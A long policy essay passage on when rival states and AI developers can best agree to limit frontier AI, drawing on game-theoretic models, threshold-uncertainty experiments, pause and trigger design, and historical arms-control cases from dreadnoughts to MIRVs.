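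Whether uncertainty helps countries agree also depends on what they are uncertain about. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes uncertainty about who will gain from uncertainty that all countries share, such as how much damage pollution does. Young's argument concerns the first kind. The economist Richard Cooper studied the history of treaties against infectious diseases and concluded that countries seldom cooperated until they had settled most of their doubts about the benefits. In Kolstad's model, uncertainty alone makes agreements smaller, and learning may make them larger or smaller. When transformative AI is distant, governments' uncertainty about who will lead helps them agree, but their uncertainty about how dangerous it will be does not.

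Governments can already partly tell who is likely to lead in AI, because they can see which countries have the best companies and the most chips, even if they can't see unreleased models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a state's incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for first place is high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap lies within a certain range, so a small gap is not always best. If transformative AI were twenty years away, today's ranking would matter less because it would have time to change.

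The case for early agreement also assumes that the benefits given up seem remote. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit of 100 is worth 91 today if it is two years away and only 23 if it is thirty years away. However, discounting reduces the present value of preventing a disaster in the same proportion, and it does not reduce inspection costs and others that start at once. Distance therefore makes agreement easier only if people notice the profits they would give up more than the harm they would avoid.

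The number of actors who can compete also matters. As chips and methods improve, any given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, so a limit that binds a few companies today may have to bind many more later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that its draft treaty would be technically sufficient if states implemented it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it. The case for expecting more competitors is strong for a fixed level of capability but weaker at the frontier, where training costs billions of dollars and few developers can keep up.

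The last premise is that less money is at stake early on. Investors and employees with large sums in AI will resist limits, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that people will also resist once they see that AI will give them power. Established companies may sometimes welcome rules that keep newcomers out, but they gain much less from a rule that stops the leaders themselves. By 2026, much of the opportunity to agree before large sums were at stake had already passed.

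### What nearness makes clearer

People who expect a late agreement think governments will act only when they can see the danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which countries manage to shut down every copy of a dangerous AI system. They take the incident as a warning of worse to come and agree to restrict the size of new training runs. By then, heads of government are paying attention and have a concrete example of the risk.

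A visible danger may not be enough, because the prize becomes visible at the same time. A warning shot could even speed up the racers Tan described, who trust only their own systems. Top leaders who start paying attention are also as likely to involve generals and industry ministers as safety experts. If the warning comes only months before the jump, little time remains to negotiate and set up inspections.

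The stronger argument for waiting is that negotiators can specify limits better once they know the technology. States can try to ban a technology without that knowledge, as they have sometimes done with untested weapons. But a ban on "dangerous AI" means little until the parties can say which systems it covers, and laboratory experiments suggest that such vagueness can make cooperation break down.

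### A danger line that nobody can locate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 and ten costing €1, and €20 in reserve that they could not spend. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither binding. They then made their actual contributions simultaneously, in a single round.

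If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, each student's fair share is 15, which costs €6. If the other nine contribute theirs, a student who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15.75. So contributing is best as long as the others contribute, as in a trust dilemma.

Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns €2 to the group, but only €0.20 of that goes to the buyer. This turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would do best to contribute 200 chips but each member would rather leave it to the others.

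The students behaved much as this theory predicts. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided disaster. Making the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20 instead of a fixed €15, made no significant difference. All 20 groups that didn't know the threshold suffered the disaster. Sixteen of them had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at best a 20% chance. The average contribution fell from about 153 chips to 79 when the threshold was unknown. Talk did not help, since most students in these groups gave less than they had pledged.

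People have to know the threshold to within a range no wider than 15.8 chips. If the range is wider, the last expensive chip isn't worth buying, because €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, comes to less than €1. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups of ten students for each of five ranges.

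| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

A small difference in what the students knew determined whether they could cooperate. When the range was 145–155, the remaining six groups had at least a 30% chance of escaping, but when it was 140–160, no group had any chance.

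This seems to favour waiting until scientists know where the danger threshold lies, but learning this late may not fully restore cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Most groups knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

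If the threshold had been $120, the middle of all these ranges, 30% of the groups that got no warning would have escaped disaster, compared with 40% after the wide warning, 70% after the narrow one and 90% of the groups that knew the threshold from the start. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions, but with ten groups per condition, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

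Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous, or how much restraint would be enough to avoid the danger. The groups that failed faced similar uncertainty.

The comparison is less gloomy if the potential loss is larger, because the 15.8-chip limit depends on the size of the loss. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the same formula would have given a limit of 100 chips, and the groups facing a threshold between 100 and 200 would have been in a trust dilemma too. Governments might likewise cooperate despite great uncertainty about where a disaster begins if they believed it could kill everyone, but nobody has tested this part of the formula.

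AI also involves fewer players. A student in a group of ten could hope that the other nine would make up any shortfall, whereas the United States and China both know that their own conduct matters a great deal. But the students' contributions were added together, so a generous member could make up for a selfish one. In AI, a single developer could cross the line however careful the others were. Free riding is therefore less of a threat to an AI agreement than it was to the students' agreements, but a single cheat could do more damage.

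Negotiators can also set their own limit, such as a maximum size for training runs. Exceeding it would not in itself cause a disaster, so they would need some other penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. An AI treaty could deny advanced chips to countries that stay out. That would make joining worthwhile for most countries even if the real threshold remained unknown, but it would work poorly against a country that makes its own chips.

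### What builds up during a pause

An agreement to pause also needs a date. Opponents argue that a pause would only store up progress, which is known as the compute overhang argument. Chip factories would keep producing, and researchers would keep having ideas. When the pause ended, developers would use the new chips and ideas all at once, and AI would improve in a jump. That would leave less time to find faults at each level of capability than steady progress would.

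*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), provides a model for estimating the effect. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year, but this only doubles the speed of research. Better AI speeds up research further. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and there is a 75% chance of catastrophe. Safety research continues throughout, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of AI capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan took some of these numbers from the AI Futures Project and assumed others. They illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

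Suppose the only developer pauses for a year at the start while its stock of chips keeps growing. By Gan's equations, the remaining work then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays completion by only five months. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 52%. If compute had stayed constant during the pause, it would have fallen to 40%, so the overhang removes about a third of the pause's benefit in this example.

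Supporters of a pause also question whether such a large overhang would build up. Companies buy chips because they expect to sell better AI, so a pause that investors took seriously would reduce orders. An agreement could limit the production of chips as well as their use. Many ideas can only be tested in large experiments, which a pause would prevent. Governments could also lift the limits gradually. But a company that expected a short pause would have a strong reason to stockpile hardware for when it ended. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a short pause on training that does not restrict hardware.

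Growing compute also weakens the agreement. Gan considers a leader and a follower who both pause, with the follower six months behind. At first, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of pausing, it would need less than six, because it would have far more chips and the frontier would not have moved. As the pause continues, the leader therefore has less time to respond to cheating and needs more monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, both countries find the agreement worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the direction of the effect does not. A long pause therefore needs limits on hardware or monitoring that keeps improving.

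### Spending a one-year lead

A leader may also pause alone, but only for as long as its rival needs to catch up. Many people who see a lead as limiting a pause in this way want the leader to use all of that time shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced systems to study.

Suppose the leader will reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and its rival in 36, and the rival never slows down. The leader can pause for 12 months in all without arriving second. If a month's pause produces 1 unit of useful safety work today and 3 units just before the dangerous level, pausing for all 12 months now yields 12 units, while pausing at the end yields 36.

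But the leader may miss the right moment to pause, either because it misjudges its own models or because its managers find a reason to continue for one more month. If the chance of missing it is *q*, the late pause is worth 36(1 − *q*) units on average. That is 18 units at *q* = 50%, and the late pause is better than the early one as long as *q* is below two thirds.

The leader could also use one month now, as a trial, and save 11 for later. This yields 1 + 33(1 − *q*). If the trial taught the leader nothing, the leader would get 17.5 units, slightly less than by saving everything. If the trial reduced the chance of missing the moment from 50% to 30%, the leader would get about 24. The trial is worthwhile if it lowers *q* by at least two percentage points. The best argument against waiting is that a company or government that has never stopped anything may not be able to stop when it matters.

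Much of the preparation does not require a pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the major powers immediately began tracking the location of all AI chips, secret data centres would become much less likely. It also suggests agreements not to build AI facilities in bunkers or on submarines. Without early agreements against secrecy, states may later not trust each other enough to stop. The case for an early agreement is therefore stronger than the case for an early pause.

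The leader may also be wrong about its lead. If it pauses for 12 months and the rival is only eight months behind, it arrives four months after the rival. Or it could underestimate its lead. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stands still, because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as it closes the gap. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

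A late pause also leaves people living with more capable systems than an early one would, a drawback that the budget view tends to leave out. Suppose Gan's lone developer pauses for a year halfway up the capability scale, around month 15, instead of at the start. The pause now delays the end by more than ten months, but the chance of catastrophe is 65%, compared with 52% for the early pause, because dangerous models remain in use before safety research has caught up. If safety research were twice as productive during the late pause, the two pauses would be about equally good. If the developer could make its systems harmless for the year, the risk with a late pause would be 48%. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much stronger models improve safety research, and on whether the pause covers their use as well as the training of new ones.

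### Triggers agreed in advance

Rivals can also agree now to pause if a stated event occurs. The trigger might be an AI system that passes a test of AI research ability, a training run above a certain size, or an accident that causes a certain amount of harm. Companies that adopt waiting periods make a similar but smaller commitment. A conditional pause lets rivals sign before they know who will lead, and they give up little if the danger never comes. It also gives them a known threshold, which the students in the threshold experiments badly needed.

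The trigger has to come early enough for governments to act on it. In Gan's scenario, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second. If governments need three months to confirm that someone has reached the trigger and to halt development, a trigger at the halfway point comes too late. A trigger a quarter of the way up leaves seven months. But AI at that level would look much less alarming, so it would be harder to persuade governments to halt.

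A trigger's effects also depend on who has to stop. If each developer must stop when it reaches the trigger itself, the leader waits while the others catch up, so it has a reason to deny reaching it. The leader usually runs the tests and can choose easy ones or delay them. If everyone must stop as soon as the first developer reaches the trigger, the leader keeps its advantage, and the laggards have more reason to cheat. Under either rule, developers who expect a freeze want to be in the best position when it starts. They may borrow heavily and buy chips as fast as they can beforehand, so a badly designed trigger can speed up the race.

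A fixed date avoids disputes about whether a trigger has occurred. One company could offer to stop all its large training runs at the end of September if its main rival does the same, and both would know what the offer meant. An agreement to stop now is just as clear, although even a willing company needs some time to stop safely. But a fixed date doesn't depend on the level of danger, and each side can plan to race until the day before. If the agreement also has a known expiry date, everyone can see when restraint will stop being worthwhile, as in the repeated game with a known last round.

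The greatest difficulty with a conditional pause is that the parties do not have to stop until they can see who is ahead. By then, the leader may be months away from an enormous prize and have a strong reason to break the agreement. Because of this commitment problem, the parties would have to set up monitoring and penalties when they sign. They would also have to agree in advance on what ends the pause, since a leader and a laggard will rarely want to restart at the same time.

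### How to treat whoever arrives first

Some agreements set obligations for the winner without limiting the speed of development. The parties might agree that nobody will deploy a system before showing that it is under control, or that the winner will respect the others' sovereignty and share the benefits.

For companies, the best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that when no clear leader has emerged, such a clause can in theory guarantee full safety and also raise every firm's expected payoff. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two teams shows how. When skill matters little (*µ* = 1), enmity is total (*e* = 1) and neither team knows its own or the other's capability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If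 the winner has to hand over a third of the prize, losing hurts less, so both teams choose full safety and each team's expected payoff doubles to 0.5.

Suppose instead that both teams know one of them has a lead of 0.8. Without a clause, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.8 and expect 0.8 of the prize. It would refuse a clause that gave away a third of the prize, because that would leave it with 0.67. It would accept one that gave away a sixth. That share would persuade the laggard to let the leader win at full safety, and the leader would keep 0.83. As in Forethought's example, the teams can still agree after a leader has emerged, but the loser gets less.

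The paper on the Windfall Clause names two obstacles: firms' willingness to join may depend on who else has joined, and they may not trust each other to pay. Courts might enforce a promise to pay between companies, but no court can force a superpower to share its gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has a reason to share. Not knowing who will win helps states sign a deal, but it doesn't ensure that the winner will keep it.

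Forethought considers several remedies. The parties could expand together, each keeping its agreed share of resources and strategic power, so that either could respond to a small breach before it became decisive. They could deliberately stay vulnerable to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. AI systems might one day enforce a deal even against the state that built them, though nobody would have tested such systems when the deal was due to begin. The parties could also make a more limited deal that shares only certain resources or expires on a set date.

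An expiry date would also address the worry that an early deal commits people before they understand what they are dividing. Forethought accepts that early agreements give up later chances for reflection, but still thinks that sharing between major powers looks like the most promising kind of early deal, though also the hardest to achieve. Like any restraint that relies on retaliation, expanding in step fails if AI improves too fast for anyone to respond to a breach. States that rely on it would therefore need to limit the speed of AI development in the same agreement.

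## Weapons that states saw coming

If agreement is easier when a technology is still years away, rivals should have accepted limits most readily on weapons that nobody had yet built. Engineers and physicists described the dreadnought battleship, the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile with several warheads years before anyone could use them, so these cases offer some evidence. For each weapon, the relevant questions are who foresaw it and how far ahead, how sure they were, whether anyone proposed restraint before the first ship or test, how the parties would have checked compliance, and what happened. In two further cases, the German atomic bomb and the "missile gap", the United States raced against a threat that did not exist.

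### Battleships

HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in December 1906, had ten heavy guns where most battleships had four, and it was faster. It made every other battleship look obsolete. Naval designers had expected such a ship since about 1903, when the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti published the idea, and by 1905 Japan and the United States were working on similar designs. Admiral John Fisher, who ran the Royal Navy, concluded that others would build these ships anyway, so Britain should be first. But Britain had the most old battleships, so it lost the most when they became obsolete, and Germany could now compete from a nearly equal start.

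Serious proposals for restraint came only after the first dreadnought. Britain raised arms limits at the Hague conference of 1907, sent a minister to Berlin in 1912, and then twice suggested a year's pause in building. Germany refused, partly because it wanted a British promise of neutrality in return. A mistaken forecast had already made the race worse. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was building ships faster than it admitted. The Admiralty asked for six new dreadnoughts, ministers who wanted to save money, including Winston Churchill, offered four, and Britain ended up building eight. Churchill later wrote that there had been no secret German ships.

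States agreed to limit their navies after the First World War, when the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger fleets. Their admirals resisted. David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, vowed to resign rather than surrender naval supremacy to America, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the main naval powers scrap many of their largest warships and build no more for ten years, according to EBSCO. He listed 66 ships to scrap, many of them unfinished. Five powers signed a treaty less than three months later, on 6 February 1922, and exchanged ratifications in August 1923, according to the Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

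The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. (The U.S. Navy gives rounder figures of 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, which have the same 5:5:3 ratio.) These limits were lower than the existing fleets, so most signatories had to scrap many ships. According to the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it was the first naval treaty to limit the great powers' largest warships in practice.

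No inspectors checked compliance, but a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch, and the parties promised to tell each other when they started a replacement. Rivals would therefore have had plenty of time to respond to cheating. Spying also helped the negotiations. Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60%.

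The conference also tried to make war less likely. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, an American document reproduced by Teaching American History, describes the plan as of April 1922. Better policies in the Far East would reduce the expectation of a war in the Pacific, which would permit arms limits. The powers signed separate agreements on China and the Pacific, and the naval treaty restricted new fortifications on many Pacific islands. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the powers reduced enmity as well as the number of ships.

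The treaty left a large gap by capping the size of each cruiser but not the total number. Competition moved to cruisers until a second treaty limited them in 1930. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Still, they had restricted the most expensive weapons of the time for 14 years. The negotiators were dealing with familiar ships that they could count and whose cost they knew, which supports the case for agreeing late. But familiarity was not enough in 1912, when Britain and Germany knew just as much about battleships and failed to agree.

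### The German bomb

Physicists had about six years' warning of the atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within weeks scientists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked his colleagues to stop publishing so that Germany would learn nothing from them. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, which was enough to make this first attempt at restraint fail. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb.

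Germany started a nuclear project, but in 1942 its army decided a bomb could not come soon enough to affect the war. A small group of physicists kept working on a reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in the New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" of what Hitler might be doing had driven Roosevelt's decision to build the bomb.

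The two countries started from much the same physics but expected an atomic bomb at different times. German officials thought it was too far off to matter in the war they were fighting, and they did not race to build one. American officials thought it was near enough to decide the war, and they raced against a rival that had largely given up. Han and colleagues' model has the same contrast between a distant prize and a near one.

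The American programme continued after the forecast of a German bomb proved wrong. In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debates, found that almost none of them challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat. The United States still had other reasons to continue. It was fighting Japan, and the project had by then acquired wider aims, including weapons for keeping the peace after the war.

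### International control of atomic energy

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1944 that the United States and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before they tested or used it. He thought that an early approach might win enough trust for international control, and that the Soviets would see being told later as a threat. Churchill and Roosevelt each met him that year, but in September they agreed to keep the bomb secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing.

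Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, were also worried about an arms race and told the secretary of war that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. As Galison and Bernstein recount, Bush and Conant hoped that the prospect of a far more powerful hydrogen bomb would persuade the government to consider international control, but the government kept its policy of secrecy. In May 1945 Conant told Bush that they had five to ten years to research the hydrogen bomb and set up an international arms commission.

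A group of physicists in Chicago made a similar forecast in the Franck Report, which they finished in June 1945, a month before the first test. They thought other nations could overcome the American lead in three or four years. They advised the government to demonstrate the bomb to other countries before using it on Japan, because a surprise attack would make an agreement harder to reach. The government rejected the advice. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so both forecasts were about right. The CIA had more information but was less accurate, and in July 1949 it still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

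The first detailed plan for controlling atomic weapons came in March 1946, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when a committee under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, published the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The committee doubted that inspection alone could work, because the same plants could make reactor fuel or explosives and inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any state that ran such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would not get far ahead of the others. The seizure would also give everyone a clear warning.

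Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. No state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union replied that all states should first ban and destroy atomic bombs, and set up controls afterwards. This was a commitment problem, because each proposal required the other side to move first and trust its rival to follow. The Soviets would have had to open their country and abandon their programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. In December the UN commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

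A better plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, and Soviet spies had already supplied much of the American design. By 1946 everyone also knew who was ahead, so the parties no longer had the uncertainty that might have helped them agree. Bohr's approach would have come before anyone was sure a bomb would work, but Roosevelt and Churchill never tried it.

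### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse heavy forms of hydrogen, and its power has no natural limit. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller discussed the idea in early 1942, ten years before the first test. According to Galison and Bernstein, forecasts of when it would be built varied a good deal. In May 1945 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, said it would take at least three years. In the winter of 1950–51 a panel under Oppenheimer thought the bomb was unlikely within five years because new calculations suggested that the existing design might not work. In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design, in which the atomic bomb's radiation compresses the fuel. The United States tested a bomb of this kind on 1 November 1952, less than 20 months later.

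The main debate about restraint took place in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort.

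They disagreed about what to do instead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They hoped its example would help limit war, and argued that the country could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee had explained that nobody could be confident of a design without a full test. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could very probably detect such a test from outside the country that ran it, so the pledge would need no inspectors.

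Their proposal suits a trust dilemma. Galison and Bernstein report that Fermi wanted to prevent the bomb but reluctantly concluded that America had to develop it if the Soviets did. A test would have been detected quickly, and the winner's advantage would have been small as long as American atomic bombs could deter a Soviet attack. But a country that cheated could have kept preparations short of a test secret and gained a head start.

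President Truman never considered this option. Acheson, by then secretary of state, could not see why Stalin would follow an American example, and nobody presented a conditional pledge as an alternative. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman's advisers recommended going ahead. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when they nodded, he said there was no choice. Bundy thinks that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but that the government should have studied a ban on thermonuclear tests. He blames secrecy, narrow staff work, fear of Soviet power and the bitterness between the two camps of scientists. No record shows that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their proposal further.

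Bush revived the idea in 1952, a few months before the test. On 6 May he told a State Department panel on disarmament that the United States could offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets gave the same assurance. The United States could then tell whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting their territory. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) also record an objection from John Ferguson, a department official, that an agreement without inspectors would weaken the years-long US position that disarmament must begin with disclosure and verification. Bush also took the case to Acheson, but by then the project had too much technical success and political support behind it. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test for this purpose.

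Stalin might well have refused to pledge restraint. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If Stalin had made a pledge and broken it, the United States might still have had time to respond. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a full two-stage bomb in 1955. The physicist Herbert York, whose work Bundy discusses, concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet test and still had time to match it. Bundy agrees that this was technically possible, but argues that no president could have politically survived the accusation of letting the Soviets get ahead.

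Testing first may also have helped the rival. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that fallout from the American test could have shown the Soviets the essential secret, which was that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Soviet designers later denied that they had learned anything useful from the debris. But the British learned the key to the design from the fallout of the 1955 Soviet test.

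### The missile gap

At the United Nations in January 1957, the United States proposed international inspection of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) tests, without result. The Soviet Union announced the first successful ICBM test that August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Many Americans then expected the Soviets to be first to build a large missile force. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares American intelligence forecasts from around the end of 1959 with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established.

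| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast of the agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. A gap did exist by then, but it favoured the United States.

The Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, because it needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that it could not hold for long, and they were already developing smaller missiles. Analysts expected them to deploy it widely, partly because they kept testing it, which made the inference reasonable. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

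Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's Guided Missiles Branch, calculated that a force of the expected size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen evidence of work on that scale. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the work. Large parts of the Soviet Union had still not been photographed, so Inlow and the Air Force could each explain the lack of evidence in their own way.

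The armed services also had money at stake. In August 1960 the Army and Navy forecast that the Soviets would have 200 missiles by mid-1963, while the head of the CIA forecast 400 and the Air Force 700. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a later CIA study by Bird and Bird, points out that the greatest exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from a larger threat. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately.

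New sources settled the dispute in 1961. In August 1960, the first successful spy satellite had returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual figure was 91. The Air Force dissented and forecast about 250.

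The fear had already changed American policy. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1960 election campaign. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the forecasts contributed to the crisis but did not create it, because the Soviet successes in missiles and space had impressed officials and the public directly.

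Correcting the mistake also carried a risk. In October 1961 the American government announced that it was ahead. Khrushchev had already known this, but he could no longer bluff once everyone else knew it. The Soviet Union had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States from Soviet territory. In 1962 Khrushchev sent some of these missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he did this to protect Cuba and how much to make up for Soviet weakness. The second motive would fit the models in which a laggard takes a dangerous gamble after its weakness is exposed.

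### Missiles with several warheads

In 1963 American intelligence judged that missile defences might become the largest new Soviet military programme, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). One answer was to put several warheads on each missile, each aimed at a different target, so that defenders would have too many to shoot down. American engineers worked out this idea, known as MIRV, in the early 1960s and first tested it in flight in August 1968.

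By then critics had foreseen that putting several warheads on each missile could give each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy all 100 silos, twice as many as it has. With three warheads per missile, it would need only 67 and would have 33 left.

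Formal proposals to limit the weapons came after the first flight tests but before deployment. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a mutual suspension of such weapons. That month, in arms talks with the Soviet Union, American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with inspectors at missile sites. Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have allowed tests and required no inspectors. Each proposal suited the side that made it. A ban on tests would have preserved the American lead, because the United States had already done much of its testing and the Soviet Union had not begun. Without inspectors, the United States had no way to check a ban on production. The United States began deploying the missiles in June.

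In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences to two sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. A second agreement roughly froze the number of missile launchers but set no limit on warheads. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Competition moved to warheads, as it had moved to cruisers in the 1920s when an agreement left them out. The limits on defences had removed the original reason for multiple warheads, but the United States still deployed 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles that usually carried about ten, or roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 missiles. The Soviet Union began testing its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and deployed them within a few years, many of them larger than the American ones. Henry Kissinger, who had led American policy in the talks, said in 1974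 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

Governments foresaw this weapon more clearly than the other three. The design worked, both sides understood it, and everyone knew who would have it first. A ban on flight tests agreed before August 1968 would have been easy to monitor and would have treated both sides alike. A ban agreed two years later would have held back only one of them.

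### How far AI resembles these weapons

AI has much greater civilian value than any of these weapons. The General Advisory Committee knew of no non-military use for the hydrogen bomb, so the United States would have lost only military power by giving it up. Atomic energy is a closer comparison. Galison and Bernstein report that in June 1945 four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, expected it to become as important to the economy as the combustion engine and electronics. This is one reason Acheson and Lilienthal's committee proposed shared ownership rather than a complete ban. A country that pauses AI gives up medical advances and economic growth as well as power, so restraint probably requires a greater sacrifice than in the weapons cases. But the leader can also offer to share civilian benefits in return for restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries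 that promised not to build nuclear weapons gained a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology.

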